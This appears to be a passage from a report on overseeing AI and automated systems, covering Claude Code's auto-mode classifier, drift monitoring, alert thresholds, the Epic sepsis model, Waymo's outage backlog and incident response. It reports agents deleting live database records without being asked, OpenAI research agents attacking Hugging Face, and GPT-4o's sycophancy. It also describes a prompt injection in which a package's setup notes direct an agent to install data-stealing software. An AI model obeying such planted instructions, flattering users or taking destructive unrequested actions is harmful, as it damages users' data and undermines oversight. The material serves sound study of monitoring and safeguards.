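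The researchers were testing their own invention. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its score doesn't measure the performance of Anthropic's product. The comparison still shows a limit of judging commands by their text, which also applies to people who read permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear.

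Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but notes that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He worries more about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. His example is a software package whose setup notes include an instruction to download a second package, which then steals the user's data. He would rather limit what the agent can reach.

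Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. Because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves, the result is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

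### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

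This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. Those who switched to auto mode before it became the default may have had more experience or safer projects. A model also assigned the grades, and its mistakes could differ between the two kinds of session.

Also, the figures are shares of flagged sessions, and the two modes may not be flagged at the same rate. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and six in each ended in serious harm. If the safety software flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions run longer, the shares would be 6 and 2.4 per cent. That is almost exactly the gap Anthropic found, even though the two modes would be equally safe. The post does not give the number of flagged sessions, so readers cannot rule this out.

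### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, but only 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

Users may find it easier to judge a plan than a permission prompt. They see the plan once, before the agent has done anything, and it describes the work in ordinary language, so they can compare it with what they wanted, which they know better than anyone else. A permission prompt interrupts them partway through the work, concerns a technical detail, and may follow fifty others that were probably fine.

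But the two percentages don't measure how well people catch errors. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, and agents may produce more unsuitable plans than unsuitable commands. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) notes that users have to turn on Claude Code's plan mode, so those who see plans may be unusually interested in checking them. A fair test would be to plant a dangerous step in some plans and count how many people notice, as Anthropic did with commands.

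The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some support for Anthropic's interpretation. When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65 per cent of developers said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 51 per cent said it had changed more than they requested, and only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. People seem to watch mainly for departures from what they asked for. The classifier is also weakest at detecting these, since most of the misses examined came from misjudging what the user had agreed to.

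This suggests having the user decide what the task includes while software checks that each command stays within it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that already ask for approval of a plan instead of each step. But approving a plan can feel like approving everything that follows. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. In one test in *Shall We Approve?*, the user asked the agent to run a routine database update, and the project's update tool also deleted three tables. A plan that read "run the database update" would have been accurate, and the user would have had no reason to reject it.

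### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how supervision changes as people get used to Claude Code. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.

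Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action (human-in-the-loop) to watching and stepping in when necessary (human-on-the-loop). It argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because what matters is whether people can intervene. The company would benefit from that policy, but its test of approvals also supports the argument.

There is less evidence that experienced users supervise well. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data as showing that they don't intervene much more often. Many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Experienced users may interrupt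 more often only because they attempt harder tasks.

A user who sees the agent going wrong can stop it before it rewrites twenty files, but a command that deletes a database may finish before she has read it. The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed, so when these users gave up manual approval, no classifier checked the agent's actions instead. A classifier that misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions is a large improvement over having none.

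Programming is also easy to supervise this way, as Anthropic acknowledges. Developers can run the code, compare versions and undo most mistakes, while a benefits reviewer has no similar way to test whether a claim is honest.

### Changes to live systems

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers rely on. According to the March post, auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. *Where Accountability Lives* reports that the classifier blocks updates to live systems and changes to their databases by default, so a person has to take responsibility for them.

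This advice is consistent with a test in which people caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, because those people were answering a stream of mostly routine prompts. If software handles the routine actions, a reviewer might see two or three requests a week, each for a change she knows to be important. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and employers should design the review process to support careful attention, for instance by adding deliberate pauses and rotating reviewers before they tire.

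The reviewer also needs to see what the command will do. In the survey, developers who inspected *diffs*, which show the changes to a file line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems without scrutiny, though they may just be more careful in general. Still, an organisation could run a database change on a copy first and show the reviewer that it would delete three tables, which is much easier to notice than a fault in a script she has never opened.

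Some actions should not depend on anyone's judgement at the time. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, users can write rules that block particular tools in every mode, and can separately restrict what a command can reach once it runs. An agent without the password for the live database cannot delete the customer records, even if the classifier and a tired developer both approve the command.

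## Detecting failures and deciding which cases reach a person

A wrongly scored benefits claim is harder to spot than a command that deletes a database, because it usually looks like any other claim. The agency may not learn of the mistake for months. Until then, it has to watch for signs that tend to accompany failure, most of them indirect, and send the most doubtful cases to human reviewers. A monitor that raises more alerts can cause reviewers to catch fewer errors.

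### What a monitor can measure

Some failures break a fixed rule. A score of 140 on a scale of 0 to 100 is wrong for any claimant. Rule checks are easy to run, rarely raise false alarms, and can also catch faults in the data. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives the example of a measurement that switches from feet to yards. A model will often keep producing scores from the new numbers.

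Detecting input drift takes a statistical comparison. Banks commonly use the *population stability index* (PSI), which compares how cases fall into categories now with how they fell in a reference period:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is a category's share of cases now, *q* is its share in the reference period, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all the categories. A category whose share has not changed adds nothing. Suppose the agency applies the formula to the number of employers each claimant had in the past year:

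| Employers | Share in reference period | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| Two to four | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Five or more | 5% | 15% | 0.110 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.125 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher is high enough to require action. The agency's PSI of 0.125 is therefore moderate, and nearly all of it comes from claimants with five or more employers.

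Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that these cut-offs have no statistical justification, because how much PSI varies by chance depends on the number of cases and categories. He gives a formula, from earlier work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, for how much it varies when nothing has changed. With ten categories and a fixed reference, the formula implies that PSI will exceed 0.10 by chance about 35 per cent of the time in batches of 100 claims, and about 2 per cent of the time in batches of 200. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) also reports frequent false alarms in simulations with fewer than about 200 cases.

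With 50,000 claims, even a PSI of 0.0004 would be statistically significant, though a change that small would rarely matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) notes that large samples make significance tests hard to rely on and that rules of thumb are hard to justify. The agency has to decide for itself how large a change would be worth investigating.

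Testing more inputs also produces more false alarms. If the agency tests 22 unrelated inputs every day, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it has about a 68 per cent chance of at least one. In the simulation behind *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), which tracked 22 inputs, alerts appeared even before the researchers introduced any drift, and they did not correspond to the amount of drift. Stricter cut-offs reduce false alarms but miss more real drift.

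Even a correct drift alert doesn't show that the model has become less accurate. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender runs a check on everyone for marketing, the number of enquiries jumps although nobody has become a riskier borrower. PSI cannot distinguish this from a real change in the customers, so someone has to investigate. Accuracy can also fall without input drift. If the share of claimants with five employers had stayed at 5 per cent while more of them became honest, the PSI would have been zero and the model would still have got worse.

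Operators' overrides and claimants' complaints can also reveal failures. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* lists doctors' overrides among the things to monitor, since a sudden rise may mean that the model has deteriorated. Complaints mostly reveal cases where the model wrongly suspected fraud, because people whose fraud it missed have no reason to complain.

### Why a model can be confidently wrong

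Many models attach a confidence figure to each output, an estimate of how likely it is to be correct. A model is *well calibrated* if these figures match how often its outputs are correct. For example, about 90 of every 100 outputs with 90 per cent confidence should be correct. If the model is well calibrated, the agency could estimate its accuracy by averaging its confidence figures, without knowing any true answers.

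*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a popular open-source tool that works this way. According to the paper, the tool's estimates usually become too optimistic when the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes, which is when the agency most needs a warning.

A model's confidence comes from the same training as its answers. Suppose that 90 of every 100 past claimants who listed five small employers had invented some of them. The model learns this and reports 90 per cent confidence that such a claim is fraudulent. After delivery apps spread, only 30 in 100 such claims are fraudulent, but they contain the same kinds of entries as before. The model still reports 90 per cent because it was well calibrated for the old population and has received no information about the new one.

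A model can also report high confidence in something it has misperceived. *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable* (Brown, 2026), a publisher's blog post, discusses the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its software repeatedly misclassified her and kept changing the classification, but it continued to drive with high confidence and did not alert the safety driver. A separate monitor could have counted these changes, which were evidence of a problem. Sending low-confidence cases to a person is sensible but not enough, because high-confidence cases may also need a check.

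### Late, missing and altered answers

The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its outputs with the true answers. Monitoring is difficult mostly because those answers are not available in time.

du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5 per cent over the next year. If the model is accurate, about five will default, but the lender has to wait 12 months to count them. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reports that payment companies often wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. An accuracy figure based on these answers describes how the model performed months ago.

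*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested how such delays affect a monitor that raises an alert when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, falls by more than 5 per cent. With immediate answers, the alert came shortly after the model began to deteriorate. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, no alert came within the simulated period. The paper proposes a method of testing models before release as an alternative, which was an incentive to show that monitoring is too slow, but any monitor that relies on correct answers has to wait for them.

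Operators never find out whether some of a model's decisions were correct. A bank does not learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. The benefits agency investigates about 1,000 flagged claims a day and learns which were fraudulent, but it learns almost nothing about the other 49,000. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains why this is worse than learning the outcomes late. Late outcomes make the accuracy estimate out of date, but if the model's own decisions determine which outcomes the operator sees, the estimate is biased, and waiting longer will not correct it.

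Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes this problem in hospitals. If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and the patient recovers after a doctor treats them, the useful warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. If doctors give less treatment to patients whose predicted survival is poor, more of those patients may die, and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way while its measured performance remains good, and that a fall in measured performance is sometimes a good sign. At the benefits agency, an honest claimant might give up after a suspension and never send in her payslips. If the agency then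 records her claim as fraudulent, the mistake will count as a success for the model.

One partial remedy is to use an outcome that is known sooner. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a hospital with a model of 30-day survival could check how well it predicts five-day survival. A sudden drop in performance would be an early warning, though the two outcomes might not always be correlated.

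### Model-based judges and human spot checks

Another remedy is a *model-based judge*, a model that grades another model's outputs. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues for monitoring models that analyze medical scans. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each radiologist's report, and the system compares it with the scan model's output. When the two differ, hospital staff inspect the case and feed the correct answer back into the monitoring process.

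This judge is useful because it reads the radiologist's report, which contains information the scan model did not have. A judge that reads only the same benefits claim as the first model adds less and may make the same mistakes. Even the judge that reads the report can misread a diagnosis, so an agency or hospital that uses a judge can't count on it to catch every error the first model makes.

Staff can measure how reliable the judge is by spot-checking its decisions. If they examine 100 outputs that it rejected and find that 60 were wrong, they can estimate that about 40 per cent of its rejections are false alarms. They also have to examine a random sample of the outputs it accepted, because these will include all the errors it missed. Staff can establish the right answers for a few hundred outputs and use them to correct the instructions for the judge, which can grade every output.

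Nobody has established how much automated and how much human-validated monitoring is enough. NIST's summary, *New Report*, lists the balance between them as an open question, and a participant at the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues asked how human labelling should interact with a model acting as judge.

### How more alerts can mean fewer catches

Suppose the benefits model scores 0.5 per cent of its 50,000 daily claims wrongly, which is 250 claims. A monitor examines every score and sends an alert to a reviewer whenever one looks wrong. Its *catch rate* is the share of the 250 errors it picks up, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of the 49,750 correct scores it wrongly picks out. The agency can choose a lenient threshold for raising an alert or a strict one:

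| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 0.8% |
| Real errors among the alerts | 200 | 125 |
| False alarms | 1,990 | 398 |
| Total alerts | 2,190 | 523 |
| Review time at three minutes each | about 110 hours | about 26 hours |
| Share of real errors that reviewers recognise | 40% | 70% |
| Errors stopped | 80 | about 88 |

Because correct scores outnumber wrong ones by 199 to 1, most alerts are false even with a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent. Only one alert in 11 is real at the lenient threshold, and about one in four at the strict threshold.

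The lenient monitor catches 75 more errors than the strict one, but the agency benefits only if reviewers recognise them. If reviewers recognise 70 per cent of real errors at the lower load but only 40 per cent at the higher one, because most of the cases they see are false alarms, they stop about 88 errors with the strict monitor and 80 with the lenient one, which also takes 84 more hours a day.

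The 70 and 40 per cent figures are assumptions, and the result depends on them. Reviewers would stop more errors with the lenient monitor if they recognised more than about 44 per cent of the real errors it sends them. If they still recognised 70 per cent, they would stop 140 errors. An agency therefore needs to measure how its own reviewers perform at each workload before it chooses a threshold.

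A shortage of staff weakens the case for the lenient monitor. Four reviewers working seven hours each can handle 560 alerts, which is enough for all of the strict monitor's alerts in a day but only about a quarter of the lenient monitor's. If they took the lenient monitor's alerts in order of arrival and still recognised 70 per cent of real errors, they would stop about 36 errors, although the monitor's records would list 200 as caught.

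*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* notes that frequent drift alerts also lead engineers to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

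Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It raised alerts in 6,971 of them, or 18 per cent. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67 per cent. About one alert in eight was right. Some early accounts give one in 15, but a correction notice, *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021), changed the figure to one in eight. Doctors had also spotted many of the cases the model identified, and only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics promptly.

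The researchers also calculated the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

According to Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, Epic replied that the study had set a low threshold for alerts, which would tend to produce more false positives. This is true, but a higher threshold could only have increased the share of cases missed, which was already two-thirds. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Hospitals have to settle how to define a condition before they can measure a model's accuracy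 at detecting it.

The same model also shows how hard drift can be to interpret. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, but daily alerts rose by 43 per cent. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

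Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker, though the study did not measure accuracy. But nurses had more alerts to deal with while already under pressure, and their reports led the hospital to act before anyone knew whether the model was failing.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at every site. According to Epic, 95 organisations were using the new version as of August 2025, and more than 100 still had the old one.

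The new version still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis patients, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To find one case that would develop within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The score needed to catch 60 per cent varied from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

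These results may also slightly overstate the system's performance. The study defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered antibiotics and tests for infection, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that this effect was small.

The method of counting matters more. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined the new version at another hospital. Using only each patient's highest score before sepsis began gave an AUC of 0.86. Using every score lowered the AUC to 0.62 and the share of positive predictions that were right from 14.5 to 4 per cent. The first method suits a hospital that puts a patient on a watchlist once, while the second is closer to the experience of a nurse who has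 to respond to each new alert. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

### Deciding what to escalate

The simplest escalation rule is to refer every case in which the model's confidence is low to a person. This treats uncertainty about a reminder letter the same as uncertainty about a suspension. A better rule is to multiply the chance of an error by the harm it would do, and escalate the case if the result exceeds the cost of a review.

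Suppose a ten-minute review costs the agency £5, and the agency values the harm from a wrongful suspension at £2,000. Even if the model is 99 per cent confident, the expected harm is 1 per cent of £2,000, or £20, so a person should review the case. A mistaken letter might do only £1 of harm, so even if the model is just 70 per cent confident, the expected harm is 30p and the letter can go out without review. When there are too many cases for the staff to review, they can use the same calculation to decide which to take first.

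This rule is weak because it relies on the model's confidence. If the model is 99.9 per cent confident in a wrongful suspension, the calculated harm is £2 and nobody reviews the case. The agency should therefore set a level of harm above which a person reviews every case, however confident the model is.

No escalation rule can find errors that look normal to both the model and the monitor, so the agency also needs to review a random sample of the claims that raised no alert. With the strict monitor, 125 errors remain among about 49,500 of these claims each day. Reviewing 100 of them a day, at ten minutes each, takes about 17 hours. Reviewers would find an error roughly every four days, if they can establish the right answer.

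In eight weeks the sample would reveal about ten errors. If the number of missed errors tripled, it would reveal about 30, which the agency would notice, but a 10% rise would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. Random sampling is too slow to protect individual claimants, but it gives an unbiased estimate of what the monitor misses. The strict monitor and the sample together take about 43 hours a day, well under half the time the lenient monitor's alerts would take.

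Finally, the agency has to decide what happens if nobody answers in time. For a proposed suspension, the safe default is usually to keep paying, because the agency can try to recover an overpayment later. The default also has to be safe when it applies to hundreds of cases at once.

### The backlog in San Francisco

Waymo's cars were following an escalation rule of this kind when they sent confirmation requests to remote workers during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who said that autonomous cars are generally programmed to stop and request help when they are uncertain. He called the events an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed.

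The consequences were more serious than Waymo first suggested. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 of the company's taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

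Remote workers can easily handle requests for help that arrive independently, but a power cut causes many cars to send requests at once. Suppose 20 workers each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour between them. They can handle 600 requests an hour, but if an outage brings 3,000, 1,800 cars will be waiting after an hour, and a car that joins the queue then will wait 90 minutes. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has for each car.

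Other problems probably made the queue worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which cars need to reach a remote worker. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. A remote worker who deals with each car separately may tell one to proceed while another is still blocking it.

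Stopping is a reasonable default when one car on a quiet street can't work out how to proceed, but it was a bad one when hundreds of cars did it at busy junctions. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, which kept them out of the way of emergency vehicles. A car that gets no answer within a minute or so could pull over and park on its own if there is room.

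At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had adjusted its driving software, trained its emergency hotline staff further and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. In the invented example, doubling the staff to 40 would cut the wait after an hour from 90 minutes to 15. If the cars instead handled four out of five dark signals without requesting help, only 600 requests an hour would arrive and no queue would form. Waymo's software update takes the second approach, but this also makes a car that has misjudged a junction less likely to request help before it crosses.

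## Stopping and repairing a failing model

Suspending the service got Waymo's taxis out of the way of ambulances, but it did not fix the cause of the backlog. A full response to a failing model has seven steps. Staff confirm that the failure is real, contain it, find its cause, repair it, check the repair, tell the people affected, and reverse the model's wrong decisions. *Containment* means stopping further harm before anyone knows the cause.

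Dated accounts of real failures only partly support the common argument for human oversight that experts can do all this quickly. Experts often stopped a failure within a day or so of recognising it, but recognising it could take them days or weeks.

### Estimating the harm

The harm from a failure is roughly the number of bad outcomes per hour multiplied by the number of hours it lasts:

harm = hourly rate of bad outcomes × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to contain)

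Suppose the software company sends the benefits agency an update that reads dates in the American order, so wages paid on 3 April, written 03/04, count as income for March. The model now makes 300 wrong decisions an hour. Staff take eight hours to notice, one hour to decide what to do and half an hour to return to the previous version. By then the model has made 300 × 9.5 = 2,850 wrong decisions.

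Halving the detection time would prevent 1,200 of them, compared with 150 for halving the decision time and 75 for halving the rollback time. An agency in this position should spend its money on detecting failures sooner.

That advice would change if a monitor alerted staff within six minutes. The total would fall to 480 wrong decisions, 300 of which would come from the hour spent deciding, so the agency would gain most from settling in advance who can order a rollback.

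The agency can also make fewer wrong decisions per hour by trying the update on a tenth of its claims first. The same 9.5 hours would then produce 285 wrong decisions. But a tenth as many claimants would complain, so staff might take longer to notice the problem, which would cancel some of the benefit.

### Confirming the failure

Software can run a few hundred recent claims through the old and new versions of the model within minutes and list the ones whose scores differ. A reviewer still has to open the payslips to determine which score is right, though she has little reason to continue once she has found the same date mistake in five of them.

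Staff can also spend too long on this step because they want to be sure before they disrupt a service. If they think there is a 30 per cent chance that a reported fault is real, each further hour of checking allows 90 wrong decisions on average. Running the old version for an hour would probably do much less harm, so the agency should roll back first and finish checking afterwards.

OpenAI adopted a similar rule after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. According to its technical report on the attack, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about a research model is false. It is also working on software to end a test when nobody responds to the alert.

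### Choosing how to contain it

There are five main ways to change what a failing model does. The times below are rough and apply only if someone has prepared the measure in advance.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Seconds to minutes | Useful work stops too, and staff need another way to do it |
| Restricted use | Minutes to hours | Staff take over the excluded cases, and harm continues if the restriction is too narrow |
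| Rollback | Minutes to about a day | The update's improvements disappear, and the old version may have faults of its own |
| Changed instruction or filter | Minutes to hours | It may only reduce the harm, and may make other outputs worse |
| Retraining | Days to months | It can introduce new faults |

Software can carry out most of these measures and trigger a shutdown by itself when a count passes a preset limit. Experts are more useful for choosing among the measures, since the right choice depends on the kind of failure and who would suffer from the side effects.

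Restricting a model requires some idea of where the fault lies. If the agency knew that dates were the problem, it could send claims with ambiguous dates to reviewers and let the model handle the rest. But if it were wrong about the cause, the model would go on suspending honest claimants. Shutting the model down would avoid this risk, but the agency would have no fraud screening until it restarted the model.

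Operators can roll back a model without diagnosing the fault if they have a saved earlier version and good reason to think that the update caused the trouble. A rollback doesn't help with drift. An older version of the agency's model would rate honest people with five small employers as just as suspicious, because it was trained on even older cases.

Providers of language models can also change the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This is fast, but even a short instruction can have unexpected effects. In April 2026 Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write even less between steps. Anthropic reported that weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Broader tests after the release showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. An instruction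 that engineers write during an emergency will get far less testing than this one.

Retraining is too slow to contain a failure, so it's better used as a repair. It's also a common source of failures. OpenAI's early assessment of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was that several training changes may have combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

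### Finding the cause and checking the repair

Once the harm has stopped, staff can look for the cause under less pressure. Experts mainly contribute ideas about what might have gone wrong, and software can test many of those ideas quickly. Anthropic found the damaging instruction by removing lines from Claude Code's instructions and rerunning tests to see what each line did.

Language models can also help people read logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, which took hours instead of the usual days.

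Anthropic tried something similar with the Claude Code bug that repeatedly cleared the model's earlier reasoning. It ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code change, using two models. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This was easier than the original investigation because Anthropic already knew which change to examine.

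A repair can pass its tests without fixing the fault. In the agency's case, 25/04 can't be a date in the American order because there is no twenty-fifth month. If the software company tested its repair only on wages paid late in the month, the test would succeed even if the fault remained. Someone who understands the fault has to choose which claims to test, though software can then run the test on thousands of them.

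Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a repair that uncovered a second fault. In December 2024, its engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next word from consideration, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, and some users began to get worse answers.

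Teams can limit this danger by releasing a repair to a small share of users and keeping the contained version ready. After the 2026 failures, Anthropic promised broader tests and gradual releases for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

### Telling people and reversing decisions

The agency's 2,850 claimants still have no money after the rollback. The harm estimate omits this because it includes the number of wrong decisions but not how long each one stands.

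Suppose all 2,850 decisions were wrongful suspensions and the agency takes ten days to restore each claimant's payments. The claimants would go a combined 28,500 days without payments. Halving the time to detect the fault would save 12,000 of those days, while halving the time to restore payments would save 14,250, so faster restoration would help the claimants slightly more than faster detection.

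Software can do much of this work. If the agency recorded which version of the model made each decision, a program can list the affected claims, score them again with the repaired model and cancel the suspensions that no longer have a basis. Without that record, staff would have to check every recent suspension for signs of the date mistake.

People need to review the claims that remain doubtful and deal with losses that the missing payment caused, such as a bank charge. They also have to decide what to do about anyone who gained from the fault. The agency might be entitled to recover an overpayment from a family that did nothing wrong, but testing the model can't determine whether the agency should do so.

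Withdrawing a model cannot reverse some effects of its outputs. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it could not undo the effects of any advice that users had already followed. In such cases, the provider can at least tell people which outputs to reconsider. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had included too little information.

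According to Anthropic's public status page *Model output quality* (2025), the company did not announce until 12 September 2025 that it had identified the causes of faults in Claude and deployed mitigations. The earliest fault had begun more than five weeks before. A programmer who used Claude's code in August would have wanted to know sooner, even if the company could say only that something was wrong.

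In 2026 Anthropic also reset the usage limits of every subscriber as a partial remedy, because it believed that the bug in Claude Code had made some customers use up their allowances faster than expected. Where the law requires a provider or deployer to report an incident, that duty is in addition to telling the people affected.

### How long real responses took

The four cases below include one from before modern AI, because it shows what happens when a failure does serious damage within minutes. Companies rarely publish long accounts of faults they fixed in ten minutes, so the cases probably make experts look slower than they usually are. Most of the evidence about the AI companies also comes from the companies themselves.

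| Failure | Began | Staff recognised it | First containment | Full containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 27 April | About 29 April |
| Claude: misdirected requests | 5 August 2025 | After late August | 4 September | 18 September |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | 2 September | 2 September |
| Claude: dropped words | 25–26 August 2025 | By 4 September | 4 September | 12 September or later |
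| Knight Capital | 1 August 2012, 9.30 a.m. | Partly, at 9.30 a.m. | About 10.15 a.m. | About 10.15 a.m. |
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI's response) | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 29 July |

GPT-4o is the strongest example in the experts' favour. OpenAI recognised that the model's flattery was a problem about three days after the release began, and started to contain it that night. The full rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. OpenAI had a saved version to return to, and users could easily notice the flattery.

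Even so, a few days is a long time for a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the company had acted on its expert testers' doubts, it would have caught the problem before the release.

In August 2025, Anthropic had three simultaneous faults in the software and hardware that ran Claude. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a bug that a workaround had hidden until the workaround was removed.

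Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users gave contradictory reports.

The first fault got much worse before Anthropic fixed it. It initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed work between servers, and in the worst hour two days later the fault affected 16 per cent of requests. The harm estimate assumes a steady hourly rate, but the rate was twenty times higher at its peak, so the last few days of delay probably did more damage than the first three weeks.

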